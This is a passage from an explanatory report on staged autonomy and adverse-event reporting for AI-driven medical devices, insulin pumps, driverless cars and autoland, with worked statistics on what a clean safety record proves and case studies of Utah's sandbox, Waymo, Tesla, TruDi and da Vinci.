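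The software does the same task for the same kind of patients at every stage, but doctors review its work less over time. For the first 100 patients, doctors check each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of them once a month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent doctors must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply for the next stage once its software has agreed with the doctors at least 95% of the time and has never missed a "hard stop", a rule that blocks the software from treating someone or passes the case to a person. Hard stops cover children, pregnant women and people with severe acne, among others. The office asks for this record "across hundreds of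 cases", which seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients.

The software loses its independence after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach. The company must report any of these within 24 hours, and doctors then review every prescription again until further notice.

Utah learned some of this from an earlier pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from its list: butalbital,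 a barbiturate, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Nolla met the board before its own launch, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

The office also changed the condition for Doctronic's second phase. At first the software could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Under the old rule, many easy renewals could have earned the software independence with drugs it had hardly handled.

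After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first phase and nobody had reported a serious incident, according to a status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had little evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the software makes a serious error with probability p in each case. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

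(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3%, and after 500, that it is below 0.6%. That may be enough for prescribing an acne cream, but a possible serious error in every 170 prescriptions would be far too many for a drug that can stop the heart.

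Utah's agreement condition is looser than a clean record because it allows mistakes. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's own tests. If its true rate is 96% and the state counts the first 100 patients, it has about a 79% chance of reaching 95 agreements. Software with a true rate of 92% would still have about an 18% chance of passing. Disagreement is not always error, since two dermatologists may well choose different creams for the same patient. Prescription renewals leave less room for such differences, and another pilot described by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

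The 3/n rule also assumes that the cases are representative of those to come. A hundred adults who signed up in the first weeks may be younger, keener or better at taking photographs than the next ten thousand. The number n has to count the right cases, too. "No missed hard stops" in 100 patients sounds like a bound of 3%, but if only ten of them should have triggered a hard stop, then n is 10 and the software could still be missing a quarter of them. (For small n the exact formula gives 26%, slightly less than 3/n.)

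The system must also stay the same. An update can introduce a fault that the earlier cases could not have revealed, so in principle the count restarts after every update.

Finally, the reviewers have to notice the errors. In the lung pathology trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer caught at most 23% of its mistakes. If reviewers catch a fraction c of serious errors, the bound becomes roughly

p ≈ 3/(n × c)

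If reviewers catch only 23% of errors (c = 23%), a clean record in 100 cases shows only that the error rate is below 13%. That limit is probably too high for Nolla, because acne is easier to judge than a tumour and Utah uses two doctors. Utah could still get stronger evidence with little extra effort by having the doctors choose a treatment before they see the software's choice.

In the last stage, a 10% sample finds rare errors slowly. If one prescription in 500 contains a serious error, the sample will include its first such error after about 5,000 prescriptions on average. Until then, the state depends on patients noticing that something is wrong.

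In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch and that the first hundred live patients were "really critically important". A hundred cases add little to the statistics, but they can still matter because they can expose a gross fault that appears only with real patients, such as photographs that look nothing like the test images.

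### Insulin pumps

Makers of insulin pumps have gone through more stages, giving the software more of the task at each one. They began by letting it stop insulin delivery, the action least likely to hurt anyone. Wrongly stopping insulin for an hour or two raises the wearer's glucose for a while, whereas wrongly giving extra may make the wearer lose consciousness.

| System (US authorisation) | What the software does by itself | What the user still does | Main trial |
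|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 530G (2013) | Stops insulin for up to two hours when glucose falls to a set level | All dosing | 247 people, randomised, three months |
| Basal-IQ (2018) | Stops insulin when it predicts a low | All dosing | 103 people, each using the pump with and without the feature |
| MiniMed 670G (2016) | Raises and lowers the background dose | Announces meals, approves corrections | 124 people, no comparison group, three months |
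| Control-IQ (2019) | Also gives correction doses | Announces meals | 168 people, randomised, six months |
| iLet (2023) | Works out all doses, starting from body weight | Announces meals roughly, without counting carbohydrate | 326 people, randomised, 13 weeks |

The dates are out of order because each company moved through the stages separately. Tandem went from Basal-IQ to Control-IQ in 18 months, after Medtronic had begun selling a pump that adjusts the background dose.

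The two trials of automatic stopping compared pumps with and without the new feature. The Control-IQ and iLet trials compared the whole system with other ways of taking insulin, and the 670G trial had no comparison group, so it could not show that adjusting the background dose was better than only stopping it. In the 530G trial, people whose pumps stopped automatically spent much less time with low glucose at night, and all four patients who had severe lows were in the comparison group. In the Control-IQ trial, users went from 61% of the day in the target range to 71%, while the comparison group, who used a sensor and pump without Control-IQ, stayed at 59%. The users' gain is about two and a half hours a day, which a trial of 168 people is easily large enough to detect.

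The trials were much too small to measure rare harms reliably. Nobody had a severe low in the 670G trial, but its 124 users contributed only 12,389 days, or about 34 years, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could have been as high as nine severe lows a year per 100 users. In the iLet trial, the rate was 17.7 per 100 users a year, against 10.8 with ordinary care. Chance could easily produce that gap, since it reflects roughly ten events among 219 iLet users and three among 107 people receiving ordinary care. Makers and the FDA have therefore had to learn about severe lows mostly after launch.

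Developers also staged the research before any pump went on sale. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of controllers, so engineers could first try an algorithm on hundreds of virtual patients. In 2012 the agency recommended three phases of human study for automated systems, beginning under close medical supervision and ending with patients using the system at home. Simulation puts no patients at risk, but virtual patients behave only in ways that programmers thought of, so a simulation leaves out problems such as a patient sleeping on the sensor unless someone has included them.

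The interoperable class that the FDA created in 2019 changed what a maker has to prove. The FDA used to approve the sensor, pump and controller as one system, but it now treats each as a separate product that can connect to any compatible partner. A controller's maker must show with clinical data that the dosing works, and must specify how the controller connects to the other parts and what happens when a connection fails. A new controller no longer needs a new pump, but a trial with one sensor is weaker evidence of how the controller works with another.

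FDA guidance from September 2023 covers the broader family of machines, called physiologic closed-loop control devices. These measure something in the patient's body and adjust a treatment automatically, as insulin systems do and as SEDASYS did with propofol. The FDA asks makers to analyse how the loop could become unstable, to test it on models of varied patients, and to design the moves into and out of automatic control. A device also needs a fallback mode for when it loses a trustworthy reading. It can therefore move between stages of autonomy without a regulator's involvement. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump, for example, drops back a stage when it stops getting sensor readings.

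Developers are now trying to eliminate meal announcements. Injected insulin acts more slowly than a meal raises glucose, so a controller that waits to see the rise responds too late. The problem is milder in type 2 diabetes because many patients still make some insulin. In a Cambridge trial published in 2023, 26 adults with type 2 diabetes spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range using a controller without meal announcements, compared with 32% on their usual treatment. This is good evidence that the approach works, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence about how often it fails dangerously.

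### Driverless cars in California

For cars, the big step is removing the driver. California rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the sequence. The maker of an ordinary-sized car must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial service. Trucks need ten times as many miles. The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk", a phrase the rules never define, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

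The mileage cannot show that the cars are less deadly than human drivers. When Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the calculation in 2016, Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its maker needs

3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The 100,000 miles in the California rules, driven without a death, would only show that the car is less than about 2,750 times as deadly as a human driver.

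No test fleet will drive 275 million miles before launch. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, and if an average ride is five miles (an assumption), those rides would take about two years to cover that distance. Evidence about deaths therefore comes after the final approval stage. The DMV has to judge from more common events instead, so it requires applicants to report collisions, hard braking, and failures of the driving system. It is uncertain whether these events predict deaths, since a car that brakes hard too often may still be safe.

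The California DMV's deployment rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the maker to drive the test miles throughout the operating conditions it wants a permit for, and to certify that the car cannot drive itself outside them. Covington counts seven kinds of change that need a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. For one of these changes, the maker must update the safety case and test for another 25,000 miles.

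Miles driven are a poor measure of readiness for rare situations, as Waymo's freeway service has shown. When the service opened, Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's software directors, told reporters that freeway crashes are more severe because speeds are higher, and that construction work and police activity can be different there. Both later caused problems. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026, and the company paused freeway rides in four cities in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The company resumed freeway rides in late July after updating the software.

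On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state because it judged the cars an "imminent hazard". The DMV's January 2026 draft of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the department investigates.

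The California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxi service from freeways but left its other operating conditions unchanged. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, and the company can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, which is the first step in staged autonomy. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the service can return to freeways.

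The DMV was right to act, even though no one was hurt in November and Waymo's overall crash record compares well with that of human drivers. A good average can hide a situation that the car handles badly every time, and road workers stand where this happens. The return in July is harder to defend. The May failures had shown which situation to test, and the relevant evidence was the number of active closures the new software had handled correctly, since millions of freeway miles may include few of them. Thirty clean encounters would have shown only that the failure rate was below 10%. The November requirements at least cover the right situations, but they don't set a number of encounters.

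### Landing in fog

Automatic landing is the oldest of these staged systems, and its steps are defined by decision height. This is the height at which a pilot landing on instruments must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight. The traditional categories lowered it from 200 feet (Category I) to 100 feet (Category II) and then, in Category III, to less than 100 feet or no decision height at all. Each step leaves the pilot less time to catch an error. An airliner is about 17 seconds from the runway at 200 feet and about four seconds from it at 50 feet.

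British researchers began work on blind landing in the 1940s. In June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight, but the Trident did not get permission to land in thick fog until the 1970s. British regulators wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. By the 3/n rule, a trial would have needed 30 million landings without a fatal accident, so engineers used two other kinds of evidence. They calculated the chance of equipment failure from the failure rates of the parts, and gave the Trident three autopilot channels so that two could outvote a faulty one. They also measured where each aircraft touched down, which showed how close it came to the edge of the safe zone and so gave more information than a record of success or failure. Using a few hundred of these measurements together with simulations,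 engineers could estimate how often an aircraft would land outside the zone. The estimate depends on assuming that extreme landings follow the same pattern as ordinary ones.

European rules also required an airline new to low-visibility landing to fly the aircraft type for six months in Category I, then for another six in Category II or the milder part of Category III, before it could use the lowest limits.

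Automatic landing avoids the usual problem with early cases. The radio beams that guide the aircraft work the same in fog as in sunshine, so airlines can practise in clear weather, when the pilots can see the runway and take over. The match is imperfect because controllers keep other aircraft and vehicles away from the beams in fog but may not in good weather. At Munich in 2011, a departing aircraft disturbed the signal guiding a Boeing 777 that was landing automatically in weather that did not require it. The 777 veered off the runway, but nobody was hurt.

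Aircraft also move down the ladder of autonomy every day. When an aircraft loses one of its autopilot channels, the crew must use a higher decision height or land elsewhere, even if nobody has proved that the aircraft is dangerous.

### Whether staging works

Staging limits the harm a mistake can do. If software had a fault that harmed one patient in 100, a release to 50,000 people would harm about 500 before anyone understood the pattern. A first stage of 100 would harm about one, and a doctor might catch the error in time. Staging also produces evidence that no laboratory can, because real patients and roads present conditions that nobody thought to simulate. But delay can also cause harm. Insulin pumps that shut off automatically were on sale in Europe in 2009, four years before the FDA approved one, and some Americans will have had severe low blood sugar in that time that the pumps would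 have prevented.

Most of the weak points concern who is in the early stages and who decides when they end. Developers responsibly start with easy cases, but a clean record on those is little evidence of how a system will perform on hard ones. Utah will not learn much about the next products from acne creams for adults. Fadul hopes to treat patients as young as 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control, which can cause blood clots. Utah's change to Doctronic's gate shows how to handle this, which is to count each kind of case separately. That makes staging slower and more expensive, and some groups of patients will be too small ever to fill their quota.

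Regulators can reverse a stage, although critics say that stages only go up. The Waymo bar is one example, and in 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of its rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. California can do this because a permit is a continuing permission that the department can narrow. The 2026 rules make this easier by letting the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather it drives in, so the department no longer has to choose between doing nothing and shutting a business down. By contrast, an FDA clearance for a robot to perform a new operation has no next stage and no set condition that would end it, so the agency has to build a case against a product already in use. Staged permission would work better for a bone mill whose maker wanted it to cut with less supervision. The FDA could, for instance, limit the mill to a certain number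 of hospitals until an agreed number of operations had gone well.

Commercial pressure is the hardest problem to prevent by design. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app, which can hardly pay for two doctors to review each prescription, so the company will want to leave the first stage quickly. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, accused Waymo of taking "a tremendous risk" in its ambition to grow. Utah has some protection against commercial pressure because a missed benchmark stops the advance, the office must agree to each step, and independent auditors review the decision logs. But the monthly figures on agreement, hard stops and complaints come from the company that wants to advance, and a stage can close only if someone reports what went wrong.

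## Adverse-event records and how they change the rules

Once a machine is on sale, regulators learn about its failures mostly from reports that other people write. An adverse-event report records a death, injury or malfunction that happened in connection with a device, but it does not establish the cause. If a robotic instrument burns a patient's bowel, for example, the insulation might have cracked, or the surgeon might have touched the bowel with the live tip. If the design makes such cracks likely, the instrument has a defect, which is a fault in the design, manufacture or instructions that makes it unsafe. Nobody can calculate the rate of these burns without knowing the number of operations.

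### Who has to report, and how fast

In the United States, adverse-event reports on medical devices go into an FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives a manufacturer 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally only to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions, and the rule does not cover doctors' offices. Most of what FDA knows about device problems therefore comes through the manufacturer.

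In March 2026 FDA announced that it would replace MAUDE by the end of May with a single system for all the products it regulates. The new system would publish reports as they arrive instead of every three months. Faster publication helps people who watch for patterns in the reports, but it does not add information to them.

Cars have a separate scheme, the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It binds only the carmakers, suppliers and operators that the agency has named, 106 by May 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five calendar days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle struck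 a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed. Companies report less serious driverless crashes once a month, mainly those with more than $1,000 of damage.

The reporting period begins when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company may not delay its report to verify the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

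NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but a company may ask it to keep three things confidential: the name or version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of what happened. These details would be more useful than almost anything else on the form to an outsider trying to understand a crash.

When NHTSA asked for comments, Consumer Reports (2026) was among the groups that raised public access to the data. NHTSA left the order unchanged in its reply, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency said that it is bound by federal law on business secrets and would keep reviewing what companies mark as secret. It also declined to collect mileage, because it regards the order as an early warning of defects and not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison. It plans to make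 the order a permanent regulation.

### How a count becomes a rate

Neither scheme collects exposure, the number of operations, hours or miles over which the events happened. Neither can tell how many events went unreported, either. Both numbers are necessary to get from reports to a rate:

true rate = reports ÷ (exposure × share of events reported)

Suppose FDA receives 100 reports in a year about one surgical instrument. These are the rates they could stand for, with invented figures:

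| Operations in the year | If half of all events are reported | If one event in ten is reported |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 in 100 operations | 1 in 20 operations |
| 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 operations | 1 in 200 operations |

A count of 100 adverse-event reports could reflect a rate of 0.1%, which might be fine, or 5%, which might be high enough that the instrument needs to come off the market, depending on how many times it was used.

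Usually only a small share of adverse events is reported, because somebody has to notice the event, suspect the device and tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer then has to decide that the law requires a report. If each of these four steps happens 70% of the time, only 24% of events are reported (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

Noticing an error is the most important step with supervised machines, because an error the supervisor misses will usually be missing from the database too. If a slightly misplaced cut, like those the TSolution One made in artificial knees, loosened a patient's implant eight years later, few surgeons would trace it to the robot. A robot that stops working is much easier to notice. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports from 2017 to 2021 on robot-assisted hip replacement, and 304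 of the 546 events in them were hardware failures during the operation. Hardware failures may be the most common problem with these robots, or they may only be the easiest to see.

### Robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) is the largest study of reports on surgical robots. It is now ten years old, but a later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls its data the most comprehensive. The study used software to search 2.9 million MAUDE records for robots used in keyhole surgery, chiefly the da Vinci, and found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient in about 15% of the reports, and electricity had arced from an instrument in another 10.5%.

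Surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States in those years, and fewer than 0.6% of them led to a report. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat this as a lower bound. In the earlier studies they reviewed, hospitals that counted their own robot failures found them in an average of 3% of operations, with a range from 0.4% to 8%. If both figures are right, about one failure in five reached the FDA. This estimate is rough because hospitals also counted small faults that nobody has to report.

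Annual reports increased about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while operations increased tenfold, so the number of reports per operation roughly tripled. More diligent reporting explains this better than a more dangerous robot would, because injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly level from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000. Recalls, lawsuits and press coverage all encourage people to report, and Intuitive had faced many of each by 2013. Two thirds of all the injury reports (938 of 1,391) came in that year. Since the injury rate by date of operation did not jump, many of those reports must have concerned earlier operations.

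Counting reports per operation also changes which specialty looks worst. Gynaecology had by far the most reports, 3,194, because gynaecologists did a large share of the operations. Per operation, injuries, deaths and switches to another technique were about twice as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. Those are harder operations on sicker patients, so the higher rates are not evidence that the robot works worse there. The study also states that the database cannot show whether robotic surgery is more dangerous than surgery by hand.

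### Devices that use machine learning

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. More than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, dominated by a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter for home use. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these are bad products, since their makers may report more conscientiously than others. Neither product acts on a patient by itself, so the database contains very little about learned controllers.

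None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. Only two recorded a death, and in both cases the family had said the death was unrelated to the device. One injury followed a false "all clear" from heart-scan software, an error the manufacturer traced to its own analyst.

Babic and colleagues also describe a kind of failure that no individual report can capture. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, that isn't a malfunction, because 20% of such patients should be free of the disease. But if the software gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong, and nobody who sees one patient at a time would know. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every quarter on changes in the training data and in the conditions of use. That would help, although makers can report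 only the changes they know about.

Faults also come to light without a report in the database. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices by August 2024. For 22 of these, they found no MAUDE report before or after the recall and no safety notice on the websites of 18 European regulators. They searched by device and company name, so they will have missed some reports and notices. Still, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, with a slightly earlier cut-off, shows the same pattern, with adverse events reported for 5.2% of devices and recalls for 5.8%. Companies must be finding many faults through their own tests and customer complaints.

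### TruDi

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where the tip of an instrument is during operations inside the nose and sinuses. The surgeon makes every movement, so TruDi is not semi-autonomous, but it can fail as a bone mill does after bad registration. If the displayed position is wrong, the surgeon may have no way to tell. In 2021 TruDi's maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning that recognises parts of the patient's anatomy and works out the shortest path between two points.

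Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared adverse-event reports from before and after TruDi gained machine learning. TruDi drew eight reports, one of an injury, in about three years on the market without machine learning. Between late 2021 and November 2025 it drew at least 100, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued.

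Integra LifeSciences, which bought TruDi in 2024, responded that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the injuries. The company said the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong, which is a fair description of an adverse-event report. Reuters also noted that the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and that the reports cannot establish who or what was to blame.

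Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in four, or from about 2.7 a year to 25, a ninefold increase. If machine learning did not contribute to the increase, the number of operations multiplied by the share of events reported must have grown about ninefold. That would happen if three times as many surgeons used TruDi and each was three times as likely to report an event. Such growth is plausible for a new product that is selling well, and Reuters gives no figure for the number of operations. Integra presumably knows roughly how many there were, and could settle much of the argument by publishing the number.

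Firmer evidence comes from FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), which records that with one software version, the displayed tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) was not where the real tip was. The FDA attributed the error to a change in the software design, although the recall notice does not connect that change with machine learning. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a new version. The error doesn't explain the strokes, which followed operations with a balloon, not a curette.

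### The investigations of Tesla

When NHTSA investigates a possible defect, it first does a preliminary evaluation to decide whether there is enough to pursue. If there is, it does an engineering analysis, which examines the design and the crash data in depth. Manufacturers often start a recall before the agency asks for one.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)" over traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The evaluation covered 2,882,566 cars. The agency had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. Of these incidents, 44 came from complaints sent to the agency, and the other 14 came from news stories and crash reports under the Standing General Order. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything doesn't have to be reported, so without the complaints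 the agency would have seen only a small part of the pattern. According to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes*, many of the drivers said the car gave no warning.

Fifty-eight incidents in 2.9 million cars is one for every 50,000 cars, but the number of cars is the wrong measure of exposure because some owners use the system every day and others hardly ever. By December the incident count had reached 62. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions, and that Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

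The other investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. It began in October 2024 with four crashes that Tesla had reported under the order, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, when the case included nine crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 cars. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or alerted the driver only just before the impact.

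According to the closing file, Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The gap does not prove that Tesla broke the rule, because the deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, but NHTSA opened a separate audit of late Tesla reports in August 2025. The day after filing the report, Tesla started work on an update to the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

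The latest published step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. The agency asks for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, exposure data that the crash reports lack. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after an obstruction comes into view, and how long after that it alerts the driver. Investigators could use those times to check whether a driver had any chance of stepping in. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 in favour of cameras alone.

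A regulator opens a file before it has reached any finding, and sometimes on very little evidence. In October 2026, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) listed four incidents involving Tesla's driverless taxis, drawn from one complaint and three social media videos. None involved a crash, and the agency opened the file only to decide whether to investigate.

### Fatal crashes with the details blacked out

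On 15 October 2026, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla had crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man. Tesla's data recorded the car's driver assistance as engaged, and other details in the filing were redacted. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and questioned how much the public can learn from such records. It is unclear from either headline whether the cars were using Autopilot or the newer FSD, presumably because companies may ask to hide the name of the system.

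Under the order, a system counts as "engaged" if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, or even if the driver tried and failed to switch it on. So an "engaged" system may have been steering the car into the other lane, or the driver may have taken over 20 seconds earlier. The written account would normally show which happened, but companies may ask to hide that field too.

Tesla has a legitimate interest in keeping some engineering details from competitors, but it is much harder to see what a rival would gain from knowing whether a car was within its operating conditions when somebody died. The agency can still investigate because it sees the unredacted reports, but the redactions prevent everyone else from checking whether it should have investigated sooner.

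### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year from cars with partial automation and about 5,400 from driverless cars. American roads have millions of partially automated cars and only thousands of driverless ones, so driverless cars generate hundreds of times as many reports per vehicle. Much of that gap does not reflect a higher crash rate, because driverless fleets must report minor damage and have sensors and data links that detect even minor collisions. NHTSA acknowledges that some companies also misclassified their systems in earlier reports.

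Waymo can calculate a crash rate, which is more useful than a raw count, because it knows how far its cars have driven. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. One objection is that Waymo wrote the analysis itself. Another is that the result depends on which roads, cities and drivers serve as the benchmark. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police, so analysts raise the human figure to allow for this. Waymo's earlier studies assumed that about a third of human injury crashes go unreported. If the latest analysis did the same, removing that allowance would still put Waymo about 73% lower, so an error in that assumption alone could not reverse the result.

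By the RAND calculation, even 270 million miles are too few to show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. The cars also ran many versions of the software over those miles, and the average doesn't show which situations they handled badly, such as freeway construction zones.

Comparisons for supervised cars are even harder. Tesla publishes the distance its cars travel between crashes with the automation on, but this figure measures the car and driver together, because drivers correct errors that might otherwise cause crashes. It also excludes the roads on which drivers chose not to use the system.

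### From burns to a warning letter

Reports of electrical burns from da Vinci instruments led to regulatory action, and the case is well documented. The robot's curved scissors carry an electric current that cuts tissue and seals blood vessels. An insulating cover is supposed to keep the current at the tip, but surgeons and manufacturers reported burns away from the tip. In a search summarised by Alemzadeh and colleagues, Fuller and colleagues found 24 electrical injuries among 605 da Vinci reports from 2001 to 2011, nine of which required surgery.

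In October 2011 Intuitive wrote to hospitals with advice on using the covers and choosing the right power source. A company that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must normally tell the FDA within ten working days. Intuitive had not done so, as FDA inspectors found in the spring of 2013. That May, Intuitive also warned hospitals that some of the scissors could develop tiny cracks that might leak current, and the FDA treated this as a recall. In July the FDA sent Intuitive a warning letter about the unreported correction and about shortcomings in how the company had designed the covers. It closed the letter in April 2014, after Intuitive had changed its procedures.

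The reports clearly had consequences, but slowly, and the FDA learned of the 2011 correction only by inspecting the company. The agency can close a warning letter once it accepts the company's corrections, without anyone measuring whether burns became rarer. MAUDE would have been a poor source for that measurement, because a recall makes surgeons more alert and so more likely to report. A proper test would have compared burns per operation before and after the change at hospitals that recorded every burn.

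### From crashes to a software recall

NHTSA's first large investigation of Tesla's Autopilot began in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which the cars struck or nearly reached emergency vehicles stopped at other incidents. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. They could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. They concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for the freedom it gave them.

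In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and locked them out of it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The investigation had taken 28 months, but once Tesla had written the update, it could send it to most owners over the air.

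NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, since nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles those cars had driven on Autopilot or how many crashes there would have been without the update. But the update was meant to keep drivers' eyes on the road, and researchers could have tested that directly. The IIHS and MIT studies had already filmed drivers using partial automation for a month. Filming drivers the same way in a few dozen Teslas, before and after the update, would have shown within weeks whether they looked away less.

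## Who pays when a supervised system does harm

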